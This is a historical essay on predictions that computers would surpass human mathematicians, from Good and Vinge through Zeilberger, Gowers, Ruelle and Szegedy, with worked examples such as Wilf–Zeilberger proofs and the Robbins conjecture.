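In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks diminishing returns are normal. He points out that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. He also mentions a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. These examples are a good reason not to assume the proportionality thesis, but they do not refute it, because Good's machines would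 also add to the supply of researchers. The outcome still depends on the exponent in the growth equations.

Chalmers also suggests how mathematics could take part in an intelligence explosion even though new theorems rarely help anyone build machines. If machines that are better at programming can write programs that are better still, any other ability that improves along with programming would improve rapidly too, for as long as the two stayed linked. If theorem proving is such an ability, it could improve this way without contributing to its own improvement.

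Good seems to have expected and wanted the change. His paper opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good (1962) had also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He later changed his mind about the benefits. James Barrat's 2013 book on AI quotes notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

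Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, combined Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike most forecasters, he also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If brain cells turned out to do far more computing than most researchers assumed, machines would fall short of the brain, nobody would manage to automate the design of better hardware, and progress in hardware would level off.

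Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Chalmers considers hardware a poor guide because finding the right algorithms is the bigger obstacle. Vinge also thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence by working more closely with computers. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He counted human extinction among the possible results of superhuman intelligence, and admitted that he would sometimes rather have viewed its arrival from a thousand years away than from twenty.

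### Predictions about theorems

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and his colleague Allen Newell published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Neither was a mathematician by profession. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A forum post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reproduces their list of predictions.

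They had some grounds for optimism. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, which by 1956 could prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. But these were short proofs of theorems that people had proved decades earlier. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the speech drew heavy criticism from mathematicians as well as psychologists. One of the mathematicians was Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time to "never make negative predictions."

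The ten years passed without a computer proving an important new theorem. The closest result was perhaps a lemma about lattices, a kind of ordered structure, that an interactive program called SAM produced in the 1960s. It settled an open question that few mathematicians had heard of. The chess prediction came true after almost forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes another prediction by Simon and Newell, which had no deadline. They predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. The missed ten-year deadline doesn't show that this broader prediction was wrong.

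Paul Cohen also predicted, according to the mathematician Reuben Hersh, that computers would one day replace mathematicians. He apparently said this in the 1970s. Cohen had won a Fields Medal in 1966 after showing that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel had already shown that they cannot disprove it. We have only Hersh's recollection of the prediction, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it without Cohen's reasons. But few people understood unprovable statements better than Cohen, and he evidently did not draw Lucas's conclusion from them.

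### Four colours and Robbins algebras

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border get different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They used the old strategy of considering the smallest map that would need five colours. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to nothing, and four colours would be enough for the smaller map that remained. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it. Four colours would then be enough for the original map too, so the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

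Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so it would be enough to rule out countries with four or five neighbours as well. Alfred Kempe thought he had done this in 1879, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of 1,936 larger arrangements of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that any smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of these arrangements, then used a computer to show that it could not contain any. To rule out an arrangement, the program had to consider every colouring of the ring of countries around it. A ring of fourteen, the largest they needed, has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

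The calculation took about 1,200 hours of computer time. No person could check it all by hand, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians now had to accept a kind of experimental evidence. But the ideas behind the proof came from people, and other people could understand them. The computer mostly did long, repetitive calculations, though it may have contributed a little more, since Appel and Haken wrote that their program had begun to surprise them with strategies cleverer than the ones they would have tried. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the doubt about the calculation by completing a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

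In the case of the Robbins conjecture, the computer found the argument itself. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to generate all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", the equations are:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The equations are true of ordinary "or" and "not". In the last one, the two terms inside the outer n mean "neither x nor y" and "y but not x". One of these holds exactly when x is false, so negating "one or the other" gives back x. Robbins wanted to know whether anything that obeys these three equations must also obey all the other laws of "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, worked on the problem and gave it to his students, but nobody solved it.

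William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, had written a program called EQP for deriving equations from other equations. In October 1996, after searching for about eight days, it found a proof that the answer is yes. Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to find two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c), and EQP found such a pair. McCune chose the settings for the search, but nobody had known how the crucial deduction would go.

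The four colour proof has an intelligible plan but far too many cases to read. The Robbins proof is short enough to check line by line, but its formulas are long and ugly, and following them gives little idea of why the result is true. Louis Kauffman later put considerable work into a version that people could follow. If either proof fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction, the Robbins proof is the better candidate, because the machine discovered it. However, it came 29 years after their deadline, and a human had posed the question.

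### Zeilberger's forecast

Doron Zeilberger, then at Temple University in Philadelphia, made the boldest predictions of the 1990s, and he welcomed what he predicted. Zeilberger (1998), in *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, compared himself to Moses, who saw the promised land but did not live to enter it. He wrote that computers already helped people find conjectures and proofs, and in some areas could find both by themselves. He expected them to go on to invent algorithms, then theories within broader human theories, and finally theories built on other computers' theories. At that point people would "have to retire, as principal mathematicians". He answered the objection that people would still have to supply the theories about theories by saying that these are just more theories. He therefore expected machines to take over all serious mathematical work.

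Zeilberger's evidence was a method he had developed with Herbert Wilf for proving identities. He credited the proofs to his computer, which he called Shalosh B. Ekhad (Hebrew for "three B one", after an AT&T model), and by 1998 he had listed it as an author on 18 articles. The number theorists Scott Ahlgren and Ken Ono once used advanced theory to reduce a conjecture to an identity about sums, but they could not prove the identity. They sent it to Zeilberger, who gave it straight to the computer, which proved it in a few seconds.

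Zeilberger was answering a common belief, expressed by the writer Simon Singh, that computers could check a statement about infinitely many cases only one case at a time, so proving it for all of them took a human. But mathematicians often prove such statements by induction, which means proving the first case and then proving that each case implies the next. A computer can do both parts if they require only routine algebra.

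Take the numbers C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. For n = 3 they are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 8, or 2³. The theorem is that for every n they add up to 2^n. A Wilf–Zeilberger proof goes like this:

1. Divide by 2^n. Let F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n. The theorem now says that F(n,k), summed over k, is 1.
2. The computer supplies a second function, G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1).
3. Check that F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k). Since C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k−1), the left side is (C(n,k) + C(n,k−1) − 2C(n,k))/2^(n+1), which is (C(n,k−1) − C(n,k))/2^(n+1). Writing out the right side gives the same thing.
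4. Add up both sides for k from 0 to n + 1. On the right, each G except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves G(n,n+2) − G(n,0). Both are zero, because there are no ways to choose n + 1 things from n, or −1 things.
5. So the sum of F is the same for n + 1 as for n. For n = 0 it is 1, so it is always 1.

Going from n = 2 to n = 3, the numbers are:

| k | F(2,k) | F(3,k) | F(3,k) − F(2,k) | G(2,k) | G(2,k+1) − G(2,k) |
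|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 4/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −2/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | | 0 |

Finding G is the clever part, and an algorithm does it. Anyone who knows the method needs only the ratio G/F, called the certificate, to reconstruct the whole proof. Here it is k/(2(k−n−1)), so the proof fits on one line. (The lecture prints it with n and k the wrong way round in the denominator.)

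People have a different proof. Choosing some of n things means deciding whether to take each one. That is n decisions with two options each, so there are 2^n possible selections. Unlike the certificate, this proof explains where the 2 comes from. But the certificate method works even on identities for which nobody has such a neat explanation.

It is unclear how much this shows about the rest of mathematics. The method works because sums of this kind have a special structure that an algorithm can exploit, and no algorithm can do the same for every mathematical statement. Even on problems suited to it, the method still needed human help in 1998. For a famous formula of Atle Selberg's, an integral over r variables, the computer had proofs for r = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Zeilberger and Wilf then spotted the pattern and wrote the proof for every r. Zeilberger hoped to automate that step within ten years,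 though he admitted he had only the vaguest ideas of how. In the same lecture he wondered whether the 2010 version of the computer algebra program Macaulay might prove a conjecture of Mark Haiman's. Haiman proved it himself in a paper that appeared in 2002.

### Theorems for a price

In the 1993 essay *Theorems for a Price*, Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would stop insisting on complete proofs and accept near-certainty. Computers would have methods for settling many questions, but some of the proofs would need too much computer time. He imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100, stating that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that a complete proof or refutation would cost $10 billion.

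Some problems do allow this kind of trade-off. Suppose that two complicated polynomials in one variable, of degree at most 1,000, might be equal. If they are different, they agree at no more than 1,000 values. The chance that two different polynomials agree at a whole number picked at random from the first billion is therefore at most one in a million, and the chance that they agree in two independent tries is at most one in a trillion. Agreement at 1,001 different values would prove that they are equal. With many variables, the complete check can take too long to be practical, while the random one stays fast.

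Goldbach's conjecture is a poor example because nobody knows a random test for it. Checking even numbers up to any limit leaves infinitely many unchecked, and there is no obvious way to turn the result into a probability such as 0.99999. Uncertainty also accumulates when results depend on each other. If a theory rests on 1,000 results, each with an independent 0.99999 chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 99%, and with 100,000 results it falls to about 37%.

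George Andrews, a leading expert on the identities that Zeilberger's computer proved, replied in 1994 with *The Death of Proof? Semi-Rigorous Mathematics? You've Got to Be Kidding!* He admired Zeilberger's theorems but saw nothing in them to support the forecast. His objection was reasonable, since Wilf–Zeilberger proofs are completely rigorous and usually take little computation. Andrews also valued proofs for the insight they give, which a probability that a statement is true does not provide. In Zeilberger's defense, published proofs contain mistakes too, so a reader who accepts one is already settling for less than certainty.

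Mathematicians soon had a chance to accept such a trade-off. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which depended on huge computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales was not satisfied, so he led a team that finished a formal proof in 2014, after a great deal of human labour.

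Zeilberger called people who belittled computers "Human Chauvinist Pigs". His examples included Andrews, who had described the computer as a pencil with power steering, and the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had said that computers only do faster what people already know how to do slowly. Rota's remark is a fair description of the Wilf–Zeilberger method, where people had worked out the algorithm in advance, but it fits the Robbins proof less well, because nobody had known how to find that proof.

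Zeilberger thought people would keep doing mathematics after machines took over the serious part, just as they still run and lift weights although cars are faster and cranes are stronger. He expected human mathematics to become a competitive sport with rich celebrities, and thought this might be an improvement. He noted that baseball stars already earned far more than the distinguished algebraist David Eisenbud.

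## Gowers, Kontsevich and Ruelle on mathematics beyond humans, 2000 to 2014

Zeilberger welcomed the takeover by machines but said little about when it would be complete. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 1998, predicted that within a century computers would be better than people at proving theorems. He made the prediction in "Rough structure and classification", which he wrote for a special journal issue in 2000 on visions of mathematics. David Ruelle and Maxim Kontsevich later expected something similar, and Ruelle tried to work out what the machines' mathematics would be like.

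### Gowers's three stages

Gowers divided the change into three stages:

1. Computers do boring calculations for mathematicians. This was the situation when he wrote.
2. Computers draw on databases of mathematical concepts and methods of proof. They are very helpful to people who are trying to prove theorems, but no threat to them.
3. Computers are better than people at proving theorems.

He illustrated the middle stage with an imagined dialogue between a mathematician and a computer, set two or three decades ahead, between about 2020 and 2030. The mathematician asks whether a set containing some fixed proportion of the whole numbers from 1 to N, say 1%, must contain three evenly spaced numbers, a, a + d and a + 2d, if N is large enough. The computer answers yes, because d could be zero. The mathematician rules that out, rejects the computer's next suggestion as unhelpful, and asks for examples.

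One good example comes from going through the numbers in order and keeping each one unless it would complete an evenly spaced triple. This gives 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, 28 and so on. Up to 177,147 there are 2,048 such numbers, or about 1.2%, so N must be larger than 177,147 for a proportion of 1%. But the proportion keeps shrinking towards zero as the list goes on, so the example does not refute the statement, which Klaus Roth proved in 1953. A computer could supply this example without any insight, which illustrates Gowers's idea that a computer could be very helpful without doing anything particularly clever.

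The dialogue follows some remarks on standard methods for solving problems. These methods are the best reason to think a machine could search for proofs successfully. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with 20 things to try at each step. There are then about 10^39 possible sequences, far too many to test. If knowledge of standard methods cut the 20 options to 2, there would be only about a billion, though the difficulty is in knowing which two to keep. The numbers are invented, but mathematicians must be doing something like this, since they do find proofs and can't be trying everything.

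In the abstract of a later lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers admitted that progress had been disappointing. He counted the Robbins proof as a notable success, but the best programs still could not solve many problems that an averagely good undergraduate could. He distinguished a human-oriented approach, which tries to make a computer imitate the way people find proofs, from a machine-oriented one. He later took the human-oriented approach himself, aiming to study how mathematicians reason and to write a program that reasoned in the same way.

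Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, doubted that Gowers' approach would work, because people's method of finding proofs may be "illegible", meaning that nobody could write it down as rules a reader would understand. Playing Go as well as a human seems to require an illegible method, and he expected the possible searches for proofs to be far more complicated than the possible games of Go. He allowed that Gowers might instead discover a simple structure nobody had suspected.

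If Azerbayev is right, the human-oriented programme fails, but the forecast may still come true. Programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level from games, without anyone writing down rules for how to do it, and a program might likewise learn to find proofs from other proofs.

The blogger owl-sowa, Gowers's harshest critic, objected to his goal as well as his method. In *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2* (2012), owl-sowa accused him of advocating "the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity", with computers and moderately skilled assistants gradually taking over. Predicting automation is different from advocating it, but Gowers also worked towards it. According to G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*, his long-term goal was to enable computers to replicate what mathematicians do, and he said that in the extreme this might put mathematicians "out of business".

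A better objection from owl-sowa is that Gowers always speaks about proving theorems and never about discovering analogies. Stage three does concern solving posed problems, not building theories. But if computers reached it and went no further, somebody would have to explain why their skill at solving problems had not carried over to building theories.

Terence Tao and Alessio Figalli, also Fields Medalists, disagreed with Gowers, especially about computers becoming a threat. But Figalli worried at a 2021 panel, covered in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What does the future of math and computing hold?*, that people would lose skills if machines did the standard proofs. That problem would arise in Gowers's supposedly unthreatening second stage, since most mathematicians learn to find harder proofs by doing standard ones.

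### The Breakthrough Prize panel

Tao gave his own forecast on 10 November 2014 at Stanford University. The investor Yuri Milner was questioning the first five winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, a $3 million award that he had co-founded. The others were Simon Donaldson, Maxim Kontsevich, Jacob Lurie and Richard Taylor. (Breakthrough Prize's *2015 Math Panel with Donaldson, Kontsevich, Lurie, Tao, Taylor, Milner* (2016) is the official recording, which takes its year from the name of the symposium.)

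Milner asked whether computers would surpass humans in mathematics in 100 or 1,000 years, as they had in chess. *Big Bucks for Big Breakthroughs*, on experimentalmath.info, is the fullest published summary of the answers. It was written by an attendee, who warns that the notes are rough paraphrases and may misattribute some remarks. Tao expected computers to become more powerful but thought humans working with computers would continue to do much of mathematics. Taylor thought it was better to ask whether a computer would receive a Fields Medal. Kontsevich thought computers would. Lurie said 1,000 years was too far ahead to predict anything reliably.

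Kontsevich was the only one of the five to say that a machine might do mathematics at a human level within their lifetimes, though he also said that developing one might not be a good idea. Tao, by contrast, was enthusiastic about computers but did not expect them to replace anyone.

Kontsevich could cite little recent progress. In November 2014 no program had beaten a professional Go player on equal terms, and another panellist doubted that even chess programs were very intelligent, because they worked through a huge number of combinations. That doubt seems irrelevant, because mathematicians would still have the proofs if a program found them this way.

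During the discussion Kontsevich mentioned a much older forecast by Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, who apparently thought that mathematics would be "extinct in 100 years". In the passage transcribed in *Kolmogorov's AI Forecast*, Kontsevich says that Kolmogorov calculated the number of neurons and connections for a head of about one cubic metre, roughly 700 times the volume of a human brain. Kolmogorov may have expected machines to take over, or he may have thought that even an enormous brain would run out of mathematics it could do. Kontsevich's comment that Kolmogorov was thinking about "natural boundaries" fits the second reading better. Kontsevich conceded that the estimate might be crazy, and the person who posted the passage could not find the original source, so the calculation can't be checked.

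Tao's predictions met with more disbelief on the panel than Kontsevich's. According to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Tao predicted that hundreds of mathematicians might work on one project and that computers might check the results. He imagined writing papers in a language that software would translate into a formal one, flagging any step it could not interpret. Milner and the other winners treated this as preposterous, although Kontsevich had also told them that "we're actually not real" and that they were probably living in a simulation.

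Nine years later, part of Tao's prediction came true. In November 2023 he and three colleagues, including Gowers, proved a conjecture about patterns in sets of numbers. Four days after they posted the paper, Tao invited volunteers to write a formal proof in Lean, and by the end of the month he had more volunteers than tasks. The volunteers still had to write the Lean code themselves, without the translation software he had predicted. But the four other prizewinners on the panel, all among the world's best mathematicians, had misjudged what their own profession would be doing within a decade, so their sense of what is plausible over 100 years should not count for much, whether they call something likely or unlikely.

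### Ruelle's case for creative machines

Whereas the panel discussed whether machines would surpass people, Ruelle (2013) asked in *Post-Human Mathematics* what the machines would do afterwards. He gave the paper as a talk in Vienna on 29 April 2013, eighteen months before the panel, and began it with chemistry.

Ruelle thinks that the belief in a uniquely creative human mind is related to vitalism, the belief that living matter contains a vital principle and obeys different laws from other matter. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius thought that organic compounds contained a vital force, and nobody seemed able to make them from inorganic ones. Then Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828 and Hermann Kolbe synthesised acetic acid in 1845, and chemists have since found no apparent limit to the organic compounds they can make. Ruelle thinks that mathematical creativity in 2013 was where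 organic synthesis had been before Wöhler.

The comparison with urea shows that very good scientists have mistaken "nobody has done this" for "nobody can", but it establishes at most that people could be making the same mistake about mathematics. A long run of failures can also mean that something is impossible. For some 2,000 years mathematicians failed to find a way of trisecting every angle with ruler and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Wöhler had a sample of urea to show people, but Ruelle had no creative computer, so he needed some other reason to think that his case was like urea and not like the angle.

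It also leaves open how familiar machine mathematics would be, which he did not discuss. Urea from a laboratory is the same substance as urea from a liver. If mathematics is like that, a machine that thinks nothing like a person might still arrive at the same theorems, perhaps with proofs that people can read. But chemists went on to make nylon and thousands of other materials that no organism produces, so machine mathematics could also be very strange.

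Ruelle considered two reasons for believing that human mathematical creativity is unique. One is introspection: we feel ourselves thinking, and we don't believe that a mere machine could. He gave this little weight because, following Turing, he did not think anyone could devise a test that a human would pass and a machine would fail. (His own impressions were inconsistent. Google gave him the feeling of a vast intelligence, but the software through which he had to submit papers to journals seemed "viciously unintelligent".)

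The other reason is that computers had shown so little creativity. Ruelle mostly agreed. He gave the Wilf–Zeilberger method some credit, but in formal proofs a person divided the theorem into lemmas, and the computer only searched for their proofs along lines people had programmed. But he didn't think this had to last. The ability to do higher mathematics appeared recently in human evolution, and he found it hard to believe that evolution had so quickly produced something computers could not imitate.

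He did expect computers to think differently. Von Neumann had compared the two in *The Computer and the Brain*. Brains are slow, make mistakes and have limited memory, but do many things at once, whereas computers are fast and reliable and have large memories, but do fewer things at once. A person can hold only about seven digits in short-term memory. Von Neumann's description was fair for the computers he knew, but it fits later AI less well, because neural networks do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, make mistakes, and learn from text that people wrote. They are still very unlike brains, but nobody can infer from von Neumann's list how their mathematics will differ from ours.

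### Guesses, checks and great mathematicians

Ruelle described mathematics as a succession of guesses and routine verifications. For example, 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, so somebody might guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The verification is routine because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². In research, mathematicians also guess which theorems would be interesting and which lemmas might lead to them, using ideas that they often can't state precisely.

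One of Ruelle's examples is an analogy between algebra and geometry. The continuous functions on a compact space (roughly, a space that doesn't run off to infinity and has no missing points) form a C*-algebra, a system whose members we can add and multiply. The order of multiplication makes no difference in this algebra, and every C*-algebra with that property comes from a compact space. C*-algebras in which the order does matter don't come from such a space, but mathematicians still ask many of the questions about them that they would ask about a space. The analogy suggests what to look for, but not exactly how to generalise it. Ruelle's picture therefore includes the analogies that owl-sowa found lacking in Gowers. He imagined a computer that would first learn such ideas from people and then perhaps develop its own.

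The number theorist Michael Harris would reject this picture because he does not think finding proofs is the point of mathematics. In *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021), he says the goal is to turn rigorous proofs into heuristics, which then help people find new proofs. But heuristics are very close to Ruelle's guiding ideas, so the disagreement is more about what mathematics is for than about what a machine would have to learn.

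Ruelle contrasted great mathematicians with sprinters, the best of whom finish 100 metres in nearly the same time. He estimated that Riemann, Gödel or Grothendieck contributed ten to a hundred times as much as an ordinary member of a good academy of sciences. They also differed greatly from each other. Riemann's complete works fit into one slim volume, while Grothendieck's run to many thousands of pages. Ruelle concluded that the greatest mathematicians are not clustered near a natural limit on what humans can do, and that it will be equally difficult to find a limit for computers once they are creative.

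However, the size of someone's contribution is a poor guide to their ability. If a great discovery takes ten steps, a mathematician with a 90% chance of managing each step will complete all ten about 35% of the time, while one with a 70% chance will do so about 3% of the time. A moderate difference in skill then produces a twelvefold difference in results, which is within Ruelle's range. The first mathematician may also be quite close to the limit, since nobody can have more than a 100% chance of managing a step.

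Ruelle did not need this argument. Any limit on human mathematicians presumably comes from the human brain, just as the limit on sprinters comes from human legs, and there is no particular reason to expect a computer to share it.

### Three outcomes

Before he described what computers might do, Ruelle interrupted himself to say that he was "not eager to see computers replace human mathematicians". It would be sad in some respects, but he didn't want to shut his eyes to the possibility. He allowed that a creative computer might simply beat mathematicians at their own game, with new theorems and proofs that they could understand and perhaps admire. He thought it more likely that it would do things quite differently, and suggested three possible outcomes:

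1. The computer proves a theorem that people understand, but its proof is impenetrable.
2. The computer proves an important theorem whose very statement is impenetrable.
3. The computer answers people's questions efficiently, but its way of thinking has no structure that they can recognise.

Ruelle thought that the first had already happened with the four colour theorem. Later in 2013 the computer scientist Avi Wigderson, quoted in Scientific American's *The Future Role of Computers in Mathematics*, called it "a romantic notion" that proofs will always be simple or easy to understand. Sometimes there is no short proof, as the results on proof length suggest, and then people have no remedy. At other times the machine has found an ugly proof before a good one, and reworking it so that people can understand it can help, as it did with the Robbins proof. It is usually very hard to tell which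 case applies.

The second outcome is harder to imagine, because it is not obvious how anyone could know that a theorem was important without understanding it. Ruelle's answer was that the theorem might imply several interesting conjectures that people do understand. The computer might prove the theorem, then prove that it implies Goldbach's conjecture and a dozen others, and a proof assistant could check every step.

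Implying all thirteen conjectures isn't quite enough to make T important. Joining the conjectures with "and" also gives a statement that implies them all, and nobody would call it a deep theorem. T would have to improve on that list, perhaps by being much shorter, or by taking much less effort to prove and then derive the conjectures from than proving them one at a time. People could measure both length and effort without understanding T, so Ruelle's suggestion seems to work once we add this condition.

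T could be impenetrable without containing any idea that is too hard for people. Suppose we define each new term using three terms from the level below, and there are fifteen levels. Writing out one top-level term in full would take 3^15, or more than 14 million, basic terms. Students avoid this by learning the definitions level by level. But if T depended on 100,000 definitions that no human had ever used, a student who learned ten a day would need 27 years just to understand what T means, even if each definition were easy.

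In the third outcome, which Ruelle introduced with "I fear", people would watch an intelligent computer doing mathematics much as a chimpanzee might watch a scientist reading a book on Galois theory, a branch of algebra usually taught at university. He expected lovers of mathematics to find this unbelievable, and replied that Berzelius could not believe in artificial organic compounds either. But the same reply could be made to any doubt. The comparison was meant to show that creative computers are possible, and it does not support this particular scenario.

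The comparison with a chimpanzee is also exaggerated. A chimpanzee cannot follow any of the steps in Galois theory, but a person can follow every step of a formal proof, even without seeing why the theorem is true, and can ask the computer further questions.

Ruelle also conflates how a computer thinks with the mathematics it produces. Azerbayev's argument about Go applies here, although he directed it at Gowers. If Azerbayev is right, nobody can write down how human mathematicians find their proofs, yet they publish well-organised theorems and proofs that other people can learn. So a machine whose thinking nobody can follow might still write papers that people can understand.

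### Where mathematical structure comes from

Whether it would do so depends on where the structure of mathematics comes from, and Ruelle saw two sources. The first is logic. A short theorem can have an extremely long proof, so it saves work to prove something once and reuse it, which produces a network of interdependent results. The second is the human brain, since people prefer short statements and arguments they find interesting. Ruelle thought that the feeling for mathematical beauty probably comes from the brain, because music gives people a similar feeling and has little to do with logic. He asked which source matters more but did not claim to know.

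The logical source is more powerful than his brief remarks suggest. Suppose that we want to prove that an object keeps some property when we apply an operation to it 2^30 times, which is a little over a billion. We know that any object with the property keeps it when we apply the operation once. Without lemmas, we have to use this fact a billion times. With lemmas, we first show that the property survives two applications, then use that result twice to get four, then eight, and so on. After 30 lemmas we are finished. (Induction would be quicker still, but it doesn't help with every problem of this kind.)

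A fast computer could manage a billion steps and might not need the lemmas. But for 2^300 applications, 300 lemmas are enough, while the proof without lemmas has about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without lemmas, and in 1979 Vladimir Orevkov and Richard Statman independently showed that the length of the proof may then grow as a tower of exponentials. No increase in computing speed will make up for that, so a machine that does advanced mathematics will have to reuse results, as people do.

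Tao and Taylor expected an even closer resemblance. When Milner asked the panel whether alien civilisations would have the same mathematics, Tao was certain they would, according to experimentalmath.info, and Taylor found it hard to see how the basic structure could be much different, whatever the language and notation. Neither seems to have given an argument. Even if they are right about aliens, the same may not be true of computers, because an evolved species might have a limited memory and get tired, as we do, and a computer need not have these weaknesses.

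More importantly, the need for lemmas doesn't determine which lemmas to use. Ruelle pointed out that people write mathematics in units of a few lines, whereas a computer could handle units of 100,000 pages. The lemma that saves a machine the most work might be as long as a book and include conditions no human would think to combine. A compressed computer file is somewhat similar. Compression finds and reuses patterns, so the file depends on structure throughout, but it looks like gibberish without the right program.

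Tao's experience with Lean gives some idea of how much of the familiar structure is human. In October 2023, before the project with the volunteers, he tried to formalise a short proof of his own. Hartnett reports that the hard parts were easy to formalise but the simple parts took a surprising amount of work. For example, Tao had assumed without comment that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, and he had to search Lean's library for a lemma to justify it. Mathematicians leave out steps that other mathematicians find obvious, and which steps are obvious depends on the readers as well as on logic. If different steps were obvious to a machine, it would probably divide its proofs in different places.

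For the later project, Tao used lemmas of about five lines, while those in an ordinary paper might run to twenty. He made them short so that many people could each take one, and their length is therefore not evidence that formal mathematics naturally comes in tiny pieces. A machine working alone would not need to share out the work this way, though a large group of machines dividing up a problem might.

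Ruelle's computer starts with access to mathematical literature and with ideas that people have taught it, including prime numbers, groups and the rest of the usual definitions. Keeping these definitions is useful for as long as people ask questions about them, because the answers have to use the same terms. Any unfamiliar definitions would appear in the intermediate steps, wherever they made the proofs shorter. If machine mathematics develops this way, Ruelle's second outcome seems more likely than his third. People would recognise many of the conjectures that the machine settled, but not the theorems it used.

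## How machines learned to prove theorems, 2019 to 2025

Ruelle imagined a computer that would start with the mathematical literature and learn ideas from people, but he didn't explain how anyone might build it. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, had a plan for building one. At a conference in April 2019, he told Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, that computers would be better than people at mathematics within ten years. Buzzard repeated the prediction to other users of the proof assistant Lean in *AITP*, a forum thread that Commelin, Massot and colleagues began in 2018. Reid Barton replied that he had heard similar claims from AI researchers. He said they knew more about AI than he did but less about mathematics, and he wasn't sure which should count for more.

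### Szegedy's forecast and Buzzard's library

Buzzard had heard only a rough argument for the forecast, that twenty years earlier everyone had thought computer vision was impossible, and now there were self-driving cars. Like Ruelle's comparison with urea, this shows that people can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about mathematics. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019) gave better reasons that July. The program AlphaZero had learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself, and neural networks were quickly getting better with language. A system with both abilities could read human mathematics, translate it into a formal language and practise on it. Szegedy expected this to produce a superhuman mathematician, which would lead to machines that surpassed people at reasoning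 in general.

He was proposing to build such a machine and evidently welcomed it. He thought mathematicians would then spend less time solving puzzles and more time posing interesting questions and giving the system high-level guidance, which is close to Siegel's type 1 world.

Szegedy's forecast has appeared in weaker and stronger versions. Michael Harris, in siliconreckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, quotes a version in which autoformalisation "could enable" a human-level reasoning engine within a decade. He asks which humans Szegedy had in mind, since nearly all mathematicians fall short of the level of a Fields medallist. The Deccan Herald gave a clearer version in 2023, in which a computer would match or exceed the problem-solving ability of the best human mathematicians by 2029. According to the same article, Szegedy had changed the date to 2026 in 2022. This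 version covers only problem-solving, not theory-building.

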